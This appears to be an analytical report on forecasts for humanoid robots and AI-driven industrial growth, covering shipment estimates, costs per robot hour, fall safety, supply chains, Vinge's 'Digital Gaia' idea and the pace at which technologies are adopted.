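Brooks's forecasts are about humanoid robots in profitable use, so Physical Intelligence's results don't directly contradict them. The company's robots are arms on stands or wheeled bases, with two-fingered grippers. They succeed partly because they don't have to walk or control humanlike fingers, which Brooks considers the hardest problems. A business could make money from robots like these well before 2036 without proving him wrong. His dates seem most likely to hold for work that depends on feeling force, such as lifting an elderly person, and least likely for work that a camera can follow from start to finish.

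## What would it take to put human-level robots into wide use?

Even a robot with full human skill would change little until companies could build it in large numbers, run it for less than a worker's wages and let it work near people. Manufacturers already ship humanoid robots that lack this skill. They shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 in 2025 and will probably ship more than 50,000 in 2026. In these counts, a humanoid has a humanlike upper body and usually legs, though some have wheels.

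### Shipments and buyers

Research firms have to estimate humanoid robot shipments, and their figures for 2025 differ. Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, and CGTN (2026) reports an International Data Corporation (IDC) figure of about 18,000. Part of the gap comes from one Chinese company, Unitree. Omdia credited it with 4,200 robots, while the company announced more than 5,500.

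Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 are further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint, which produced the 22,000 estimate, counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

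Most of these robots don't do the work the forecasts are about. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026: 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to guiding visitors in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 3,900 of the 22,000 robots. In December, Counterpoint still described their use there as proof of concept. Most of the recent growth has come from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

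Smart Analytics Global, the firm behind the count of 19,100, seems to contradict this. Its founder said that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But Counterpoint's categories also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes entertainers and guides, so the two firms may be using different labels.

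Counterpoint's earlier forecast for 2027 has had mixed success so far. The company expected more than 100,000 humanoid robots to have been installed by then, which looks likely. It also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of that year's installations, about four times the share that factories and warehouses had in early 2026.

### What the forecasters expect

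Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in California in October 2026. The company designed the line to make a million robots a year and has a long-term target of 10 million a year at a second factory in Texas. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk aims to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. That annual rate would be roughly 20 times the expected output of all humanoid makers in 2026.

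Musk was more cautious about sales, saying that deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027, and Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla itself will be the first big user. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*).

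In 2025, Figure, an American startup that has raised almost $2 billion, announced a factory that could initially make 12,000 robots a year. Actual American output is far lower. If Chinese makers had more than 97% of the 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, makers elsewhere shipped fewer than 600 in total.

Banks and research firms have published longer-range forecasts. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) predicts more than a billion humanoid robots in use by 2050, with slow growth until the mid-2030s. Goldman Sachs (2024) predicted shipments of 1.4 million in 2035, four times its estimate of a year earlier. Its *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) seems to keep that figure, since it equates a 30% Korean share in 2035 with 412,000 robots, which implies a total of about 1.4 million. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000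 shipments in 2030. Interact Analysis's *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) predicts only about 700,000 in 2035.

Revenue forecasts differ far more. For 2035, Interact Analysis expects $15 billion and Goldman Sachs $38 billion. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots* forecasts $300 billion or, if things go well, $750 billion, 50 times the lowest forecast.

All these forecasters have something to sell. Tesla and Figure need investors, the research firms sell reports to the industry, and Roland Berger sells advice on entering it. Goldman Sachs (2024) warns readers of its full report that it may have a conflict of interest. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot mulls Hong Kong IPO next year* cites unnamed sources who said Morgan Stanley had joined the banks preparing AgiBot's share sale. That was some months after the bank's billion-robot forecast, so it doesn't show that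 the bank inflated its forecast to win the work. But a bank that hopes for such business has little reason to publish a pessimistic forecast.

### Sixteen doublings

Morgan Stanley's forecast can be checked against the growth of earlier products. Going from 15,000 robots in 2025 to a billion takes

log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000) ≈ 16 doublings.

Over 25 years, that is one doubling every 19 months, or growth of 56% a year. Starting from 13,000 or 18,000 changes the doubling time by less than a month.

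Brooks calculates that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for any complex technology. If the number of humanoid robots grew at that rate, there would be about 47 million in 2050 and a billion around 2060.

| Product | Period | Number in use | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles in the United States | 1900–1920 | 8,000 to 9.2 million | 24 months |
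| Motor vehicles in the United States | 1920–1930 | 9.2 million to 26.7 million | 78 months |
| Industrial robots worldwide | 1973–2024 | 3,000 to 4.7 million | 58 months |
| Humanoids, as forecast by Morgan Stanley | 2025–2050 | 15,000 to 1 billion | 19 months |

Early growth rates are a poor guide to later ones. The number of motor vehicles in the United States doubled every two years for two decades, then grew much more slowly once a large share of families had one. Shipments of humanoid robots are now tripling in a year, but the forecast requires fast growth to continue long after the customers who are easiest to sell to have bought theirs.

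Smartphones did grow fast enough, with a billion in use by 2012, about 16 years after the first went on sale. However, they replaced phones people already carried, network operators often spread the cost over a contract, and electronics factories could already make most of the parts. A humanoid robot weighs a few hundred times as much as a phone and has to earn back its price.

Keeping a billion robots in use would also mean replacing them as they wore out. If each lasted five years, factories would have to make 200 million a year, more than twice the number of motor vehicles they make now.

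### Motors, gears and hands

A humanoid moves its joints with actuators, which combine a motor, gears, sensors and a controller. A motor small enough to fit in a joint spins fast but with little turning force, so a set of gears called a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute with nearly 100 times the turning force. The gears must fit together very precisely, because if a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by more than a millimetre.

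Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said the slowest part of the supply chain would determine how many Tesla can make. The hardest part is the hand, which needs custom gears and has to survive constant use. A hand that grips something every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, closes 1.7 million times a year. If its gears wear out after half a million grips, someone has to replace them more than three times a year. A two-fingered gripper has far fewer parts to wear out, so it will probably reach factories in large numbers first.

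Robot arms can already last for years. One of Brooks's Sawyer robots, which had no legs, worked in an Oregon factory for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break. No walking humanoid has a comparable public record.

China's biggest advantage is in parts. Morgan Stanley found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries, and nearly every robot developer in the world buys critical components from China or elsewhere in Asia. Even Tesla has approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce parts for Optimus.

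Many of the suppliers already make similar parts for other products. *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, describes a company that started with motors for home appliances and now makes small motors for robot hands. An executive there said a hand that pulls its fingers with artificial tendons needs 15 or 16 motors. A million robots with two such hands each would need at least 30 million. The company can use its existing factory and workforce, but robot parts were only 0.77% of its sales in the first half of 2026, so large demand is not yet proven. South Korea's makers of car steering and braking systems are the main alternative to Chinese suppliers, and Goldman Sachs expects them to support about 74,000 humanoids by 2030.

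The motors also need strong permanent magnets made with rare earths, and China makes about 90% of these magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Musk said this was affecting Optimus. At two kilograms of magnets per robot, a million robots would need 2,000 tonnes, less than 1% of the world's annual output. Making 100 million robots a year would take nearly all of it. A government could therefore use export controls to delay a foreign robot maker long before the world ran short of magnets.

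Batteries limit working hours more than they limit production. A one-kilowatt-hour battery weighs about 5 kilograms and would run a 500-watt robot for two hours. The robot would have to carry 20 kilograms of batteries to work a full eight-hour shift on one charge. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids ran for minutes rather than hours and couldn't recharge themselves. Makers have since improved on this with batteries that can be swapped while the robot stays on, as IDC observed at a robot half-marathon in Beijing that April. Swapping lets a robot work nearly all day if the owner buys spare batteries and a person or machine changes them.

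### The cost of a robot hour

A business will compare a robot with the wage it pays now. The cost of one hour's worth of human work is roughly

The cost of having a robot do an hour's worth of a person's work is (price ÷ lifetime hours + yearly maintenance ÷ yearly hours + supervisor's hourly pay ÷ robots supervised + hourly electricity cost) ÷ the robot's speed compared with a person.

Prices vary widely. IDC put 2025 revenue at $440 million for 18,000 robots, which works out to about $24,000 each, but many were small machines for shows and laboratories. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at about $200,000 in 2024, and expects it to fall to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050.

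Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts three years and works 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts a day. Maintenance costs 15% of its price each year, a supervisor paid $30 an hour looks after five robots, and electricity costs 7.5 cents an hour. In total, the robot costs about $12 an hour. If it works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $24 by robot, compared with $30 for a worker who costs $30 an hour. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

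| Assumption | Starting value | Worse value | Cost | Better value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per supervisor | 5 | 1 | $72 | 50 | $13 |
| Speed compared with a person | Half | A quarter | $48 | The same | $12 |
| Hours worked per year | 4,000 | 1,000 | $60 | 8,000 | $18 |
| Price | $50,000 | $150,000 | $48 | $25,000 | $18 |
| Working life | 3 years | 1 year | $41 | 6 years | $20 |
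| Yearly maintenance | 15% of price | 30% | $28 | 7.5% | $22 |

The amount of supervision a robot needs can vary the most. A robot that needs one person's full attention can't save money unless it works faster than that person, however cheap it is. For the same proportional change, speed matters most, because doubling it halves the whole cost of a task, while halving the robot's price saves only a quarter. Speed should account for failures, since a robot that has to repeat half its work is only half as productive. Better software could therefore lower costs more than cheaper parts would.

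Roland Berger projects an operating cost of $2 an hour. The formula gives $1.84 for a $20,000 robot that lasts five years, works 6,000 hours a year at human speed and shares a supervisor with 49 others. The projection is therefore possible, but only if nearly all of these conditions hold at once.

Musk has claimed that Optimus could do five times as much work in a year as a person because it can run day and night, according to a profile of Brooks in Deccan Herald. A year has 8,760 hours, 4.4 times as many as a person works, so even a robot that never stopped for charging or repair would have to be about 14% faster than a person to do that much. In the $24 example, the robot works twice as many hours as a person at half the speed, so it replaces one worker.

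### A machine that can fall on people

A walking robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, much as a person does. If its software fails or someone bumps it, it falls. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases

70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

when it falls flat, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from nine metres. Its motors may also be swinging its limbs hard to recover. Brooks won't go within three feet of one.

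The usual safety device makes this worse. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot without power may collapse onto whoever pressed it. Brooks's earlier company had a milder form of this problem with robot arms that could drop onto a worker, and solved it with a circuit that uses the current from the moving motors as a brake. Brakes alone wouldn't be enough for a robot stopped in the middle of a step, because it would topple with its legs locked.

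Makers can reduce the danger from falls by building smaller robots. A robot with half the weight and two-thirds the height releases about a third as much energy when it falls. But Brooks points out that light robots can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, and care of the elderly is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids.

Existing safety standards mostly assume that a robot is stable when its power is off. In 2025 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. Such standards usually take about three years, and this one wouldn't cover homes. Until there is a standard, many factories will keep humanoids behind barriers or away from staff, which removes much of the benefit of a robot that fits into spaces built for people.

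Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another standards organisation, told the writer of the Brooks profile that humanoids aren't inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and that remotely operated ones in homes are "new territory". The American company 1X planned to sell a home humanoid for $20,000 in 2026, with its staff controlling it remotely for some tasks. It said new mechanisms made the robot uniquely safe around people. Figure's former head of product safety is suing the company, claiming it fired him after he tried to introduce strict safety guidelines. Figure denies this and says he performed poorly.

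### Does the robot need legs?

The main argument for the human form is that people have built stairs, door handles and tools to suit their own bodies. A robot of the same shape could take over a job without the workplace being rebuilt, and one design could do many jobs, which would spread the cost of development over more sales. A company that spends $5 billion developing a general-purpose robot and sells a million adds $5,000 to the cost of each, the same as a company that spends $5 million on a specialized machine and sells 1,000. The argument therefore depends on large sales, and a humanoid that can do only a few jobs loses its main advantage.

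A humanlike shape also makes it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people. But arms and hands provide most of that benefit, and a robot can have those without legs. A robot on a wide, wheeled base uses no energy to stand still and stays upright when someone presses the emergency stop button. It can't climb stairs, but most factories, warehouses and hospitals already have level floors, ramps and lifts for trolleys.

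The market is moving toward wheels. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to grow fastest, by about 120% a year to 2030, and the AgiBot model working on electronics and car-parts production lines has wheels. Unitree, which might be the market leader if wheeled machines were excluded, objects to counting them as humanoids. Brooks predicts that companies will still call their robots "humanoid" when the robots have wheels, grippers and sometimes a third arm. Forecasts of humanoid numbers could then come true partly because the meaning of the word had changed.

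Specialised machines are harder competition for humanoids, because a machine built for one repetitive job is usually faster and more reliable than a general one. Companies install more than 500,000 industrial robots a year. Humanoids have a better chance at work that changes too often to justify a special machine. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes walking warehouse robots, argues that humanoids don't need human-level dexterity to be worth buying. He is probably right about moving boxes, although a wheeled robot could do much of that too.

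Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million of the billion humanoids it forecasts to do repetitive, simple and structured work, mostly in industry and commerce. Wheeled robots and specialised machines are best suited to that work. Legs are most useful in homes, where Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million humanoids by 2050, with one in about 10% of American households. The head of one humanoid company, whom Brooks quotes without naming, has promised to reach the same 10% by 2030.

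## Would superintelligence bring the robots and embedded computers with it?

Most forecasts of robot numbers assume that people will keep designing the robots and running the factories. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* states this assumption and leaves aside what superintelligent AI might do in their place. If superintelligence came first, capable robots might follow much sooner than those forecasts suggest. Vinge also considered the reverse, that computers in everyday objects could give rise to superintelligence.

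### A forecast that needed no AI

Weiser wrote in 1991 that "no revolution in artificial intelligence is needed, merely computers embedded in the everyday world." His example was an appointment diary that writes itself. A badge identifies each person in the room, and a program can look up which files are open on the room's screen. The program can then record who met and what the meeting was probably about, without understanding the files.

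He was right about the devices themselves, since people had connected billions of objects before ChatGPT appeared. The main obstacles to connecting a trillion are power, installation and upkeep, and superintelligence would ease some of these more than others. It could write security updates cheaply and make different companies' products work together, and capable robots could attach the sensors. But it couldn't make a radio signal deliver more energy to a tag 20 metres away.

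Superintelligence might even reduce demand for embedded computers. A shop puts a chip in each shirt partly because its cameras can't reliably tell one stack of shirts from another. If AI could tell the stacks apart from ordinary video, the shop would have less reason to buy the chips.

### Digital Gaia

Vinge named the reverse scenario "Digital Gaia" in an essay for IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* (2008). In this scenario, the world's network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. It would be nothing like a human mind, and he thought it would be hard to deny because "reality itself would wake up". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) called the scenario a "clearcut, credible path".

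The scenario rests on several assumptions, most of which appear in notes for an earlier lecture, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*:

1. Computer hardware keeps improving exponentially for long enough.
2. Nearly every object contains a networked processor, with sensors and often some means of acting on its surroundings.
3. Each object knows what it is and where it is, and can communicate with its neighbours, so that messages can in principle cross the world.
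4. The network as a whole then becomes intelligent.

The first three describe an extreme version of Weiser's forecast. Only the fourth would produce superintelligence, and Vinge gave no mechanism for it.

Embedded computers would also be weak, even collectively. An efficient microcontroller uses roughly 10 picojoules per instruction, so on 10 microwatts it can execute about a million instructions a second. A trillion such devices would execute 10^18 a second, about as many operations as 1,000 H100 chips, and the world already has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Phones are much more powerful, and a billion recent ones might match 10 million H100s on paper. But a single large model needs fast links between chips, and chips in a data centre exchange data thousands of times faster than phones can over a mobile network.

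In the same report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi point out that a camera sensor's million light detectors work independently, so together they are no smarter than one. They were writing about consciousness, but a trillion thermostats and price labels are limited in a similar way, because connecting them moves data around without combining them to solve any problem.

Vinge knew that software was the weak point. In another talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he suggested that people might never figure out how to "do the software". Treder (2008) likewise argued in *Vinge's Singularity* that even if engineers could put a supercomputer into a grain of sand and link millions of them, they would still lack the software and an understanding of how intelligence arises.

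Developers of language models have since found one way to get the software, by training a large network on text using closely linked chips. Nobody has demonstrated a comparable way to train a trillion scattered sensors. If AI does come to sense the world through everyday objects, it will more likely run in data centres and query the objects from there. The objects would then extend a superintelligence that already existed.

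### From remote work to manual work

The link from superintelligence to robots is stronger. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and predictions about how objects move. He adds that machines have long done skilled physical work under human control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate on patients. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

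Physical Intelligence's T-shirt test is a partial check on this argument, because its remote operators failed about a fifth of the time. The operators had human intelligence, so something else caused the failures, such as the controls, the grippers, the lack of touch or the lack of practice. An AI could send commands straight to the joints and practise for far longer, which would remove some of these problems. It would still have to use the same grippers until somebody built better ones.

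In 2008 some technologists doubted that intellect alone would produce human-level robots. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, told IEEE Spectrum that even if machines became more capable intellectually, he didn't see how they would match people's ability to use their fingers. Brooks made dexterity part of the definition of AGI, writing that a true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

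By that definition, AGI can't arrive before dexterous robots do. But AI has since surpassed four-year-olds at language and most adults at mathematics, while robots still handle jars clumsily. The cognitive forecast can therefore come true well before the physical one, as definitions such as TED-AI allow. Superintelligence probably doesn't require robots, though it may well take something close to superintelligence for robots to spread quickly.

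### Factories that build factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe how AI might transform physical production. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they expect three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI plans production and tells workers what to do. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
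- **Robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
- **Atomically precise manufacturing.** Tiny machines build products, including copies of themselves, by placing individual atoms or molecules. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss doubling times as short as a week.

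They also think the case for a feedback loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. AI researchers need new ideas, which get harder to find, while a robot factory can grow by making more of what it already makes. If everything doubles, including the robots, mines and power stations, output should roughly double too.

Binder calculates the speed of this growth from government accounts that record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. For a single industry that reinvests everything, the calculation reduces to

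growth rate = (output left after materials ÷ machinery needed per unit of yearly output) − share of machinery that wears out each year.

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and needs 60 cents' worth of machines and buildings, a tenth of which wear out every year. The growth rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.73, so output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.95 years. If production needed twice as much machinery, doubling would take 2.2 years. Binder uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, and gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of the total.

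Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. Binder calculates that if robots removed the need for human workers, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

Investors would have a strong reason to build the robots. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. If it worked at half a person's speed for 4,000 hours a year, it would earn back its price in six months, excluding maintenance costs, which is still an excellent return.

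These robots need not look like people. Binder expects mostly factory arms, self-driving excavators and manipulators on mobile bases. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* also rejects the idea that advanced factories would be full of humanoids. An industrial explosion could therefore happen without producing the billion humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts.

### Delays that thinking can't remove

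The tenfold gain from AI-directed labour has little historical support. Even if office workers moving into physical jobs doubled that workforce, each worker would still have to produce five times as much. According to figures in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), output per hour in American manufacturing rose 72% between 1919 and 1929, by far its best decade between 1879 and 1953. At that pace, a fivefold rise would take about 30 years. AI could beat that pace by spreading the best factories' methods everywhere at once and running idle machines at night. But someone would soon have to build more machines for the extra workers.

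Robot factories face several kinds of delay, one of which is that some experiments take a fixed time. For example, showing that a robot hand can last five years in steady factory use takes about 8.6 million grips, or 100 days at one grip a second. An AI could test many designs at once and use simulation to reject bad ones first, but it would still have to wait for the result.

Construction takes longer, and the time varies widely. Tesla's Shanghai factory delivered its first cars within a year of breaking ground in 2019, while TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took more than three years to reach mass production. Permits can add years before construction starts. In the United States, full federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years in the 2010s. New mines often take more than a decade from discovery to production.

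Such delays slow growth because this year's new factories were paid for out of the smaller output of an earlier year. If output would double every year without any delay, the growth rate g with a delay of L years satisfies

g = 0.69 × e^(−g × L).

| Years between paying for new capacity and using it | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year |
| 1 | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 4.6 years |

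Even if every investment took as long as a new mine, output would double in under five years, compared with decades today, so ordinary delays weaken the forecast without refuting it. Binder argues that mining matters little because it makes up only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would barely slow the rest of the economy. This argument is more convincing about costs than about time. If factories can't get more copper for ten years, it doesn't help that copper is a small part of their budget, although existing mines could expand, more copper could be recycled, and aluminium could replace it for some purposes.

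Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need so much equipment. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year on a similar schedule. That is not much faster than the present trend, if it lasted. Epoch AI estimates that humanoid production was doubling every six months in 2025, and at that rate it would reach ten million a year in under five years. But demand would probably run out long before then without AI that enabled the robots to do useful work.

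A few tasks might also resist automation. Binder reckons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn, but if it needs licensed electricians, the shortage would come much sooner.

Governments could stop the process altogether, though Binder thinks this would be very hard because any place that allowed the robots would become much richer and militarily stronger than its neighbours. Military rivalry makes this plausible, but governments have restricted profitable technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops for decades. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building automated industry. If so, the country that develops superintelligence first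 might not be the one that builds the most robots.

Atomically precise manufacturing is much more speculative. Living things can copy themselves quickly, and duckweed can double in a few days, but nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works this way. A three-month delay in putting new capacity to work would stretch a doubling time of one week to more than five weeks. Without that delay, one tonne of machinery that doubled every week would reach a trillion tonnes in 40 weeks, roughly the mass of everything people have built. Land, materials and waste heat would soon limit such growth, so the doubling time is a poor guide to how large the industry could become.

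### How electric motors spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that advanced AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank based on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In their account, as described in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws then change to suit them. Each step takes time, and experience with real use feeds back into research, so a laboratory can't race ahead to superintelligence on its own.

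Their argument is mainly about what happens after a technology is invented, so it doesn't depend on AI models being disappointing, and an impressive new model wouldn't refute it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned readers who had started to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood the argument.

Factory electrification is the standard historical example of slow adoption. According to Devine, a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Devine puts the share at 78% in 1929.

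The early motors changed little because owners used them only to replace the steam engines that turned their factories' shafts. In 1895 a visitor to a Connecticut textile mill found one motor turning the old shafts to run 1,200 looms. Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually did the same for each machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

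David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that the start was slow mainly because scrapping working factories was unprofitable. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which it did after about 1914. For three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. In the 1920s the gap rose to more than 5% a year.

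Superintelligence could shorten some of this delay. AI might work out a better factory layout in days, where managers took decades. Old factories would still be worth keeping until they wore out or a new one became cheap enough to justify scrapping the old one. Adoption would also depend on wages. After mass immigration ended, American industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, which encouraged owners to use labour more efficiently. If AI pushed millions of office workers into competition for manual jobs, wages for those jobs could fall, making robots less attractive.

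According to Devine's figures, total power capacity in American factories trebled between 1899 and 1919, while the electric share rose from under 5% to just over half. Electric capacity therefore grew about 30-fold, doubling about every four years. Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from starting so small, and robots are starting small as well.

### Why chatbots are a poor guide to machinery

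People who expect rapid change point to how quickly the public adopted chatbots. Binder notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

Chatbots weaken the argument that people will hold back from new technology out of caution, but they were easier to adopt than robots would be. A new chatbot user already owned a phone or computer, paid little or nothing, and could stop at any time. A robot buyer must pay in advance, make room for the machine, and accept that a mistake may break something or hurt someone. The manufacturer must also build each robot, whereas a software company can serve another customer with part of a chip it already owns. Even with chatbots, people tried the product much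 sooner than they reorganised work around it, and by the end of 2025 AI was assisting with under 6% of work tasks.

Binder has a better argument for fast physical adoption. He expects AI workers to spread the way newly arrived skilled workers do, because they can adapt to an employer's existing methods. Unlike an electric motor, a good enough robot could learn the layout of an old mill, which would remove much of the delay that David and Wright describe. But this argument applies only once robots are nearly as adaptable as people. Robots sold before then will still need tidy workplaces and staff to help them.

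### The odds of getting all three

These links affect the chance that all three predictions come true. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence, capable robots and computers in almost every object a 50% chance each by some date. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If either all three happen or none do, it is 50%.

The evidence suggests something in between. For example, robots might have an 80% chance if superintelligence arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which still averages 50%. If the embedded computers don't depend on either, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%.

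| How the forecasts are linked | All three come true | At least one comes true | All three, once superintelligence has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% | 25% |
| Robots depend strongly on superintelligence; embedded computers don't | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| They stand or fall together | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The forecaster gives each technology the same 50% in every row, so readers can't work out the chance of getting all three from the individual forecasts alone. A single figure for all three together doesn't show how likely each one is. Someone who says "20%" might think superintelligence likely and a trillion embedded computers unlikely, or the reverse, and each belief would justify different plans. Readers also couldn't tell how far to revise the figure after news about only one of the three.

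Forecasts can also be correlated because they share a cause. All three technologies need chips, and Vinge warned in 2005 that dependence on semiconductors gave civilisation a single point of failure. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would delay all three, even if none of them needed the others.

Son predicted superintelligence by 2047 but 10 billion smart robots by 2040. If the robots depend on advanced AI, that AI has to arrive well before 2047. Suppose production reaches 20 million robots a year four years after AGI, in line with Binder's schedule, and then doubles annually. If none wore out, the total would reach 10 billion about eight years later, so AGI would have to arrive by 2028 to meet Son's 2040 deadline. If production doubled only every two years, reaching 10 billion would take about 18 years from AGI, so AGI would have had to arrive in 2022.
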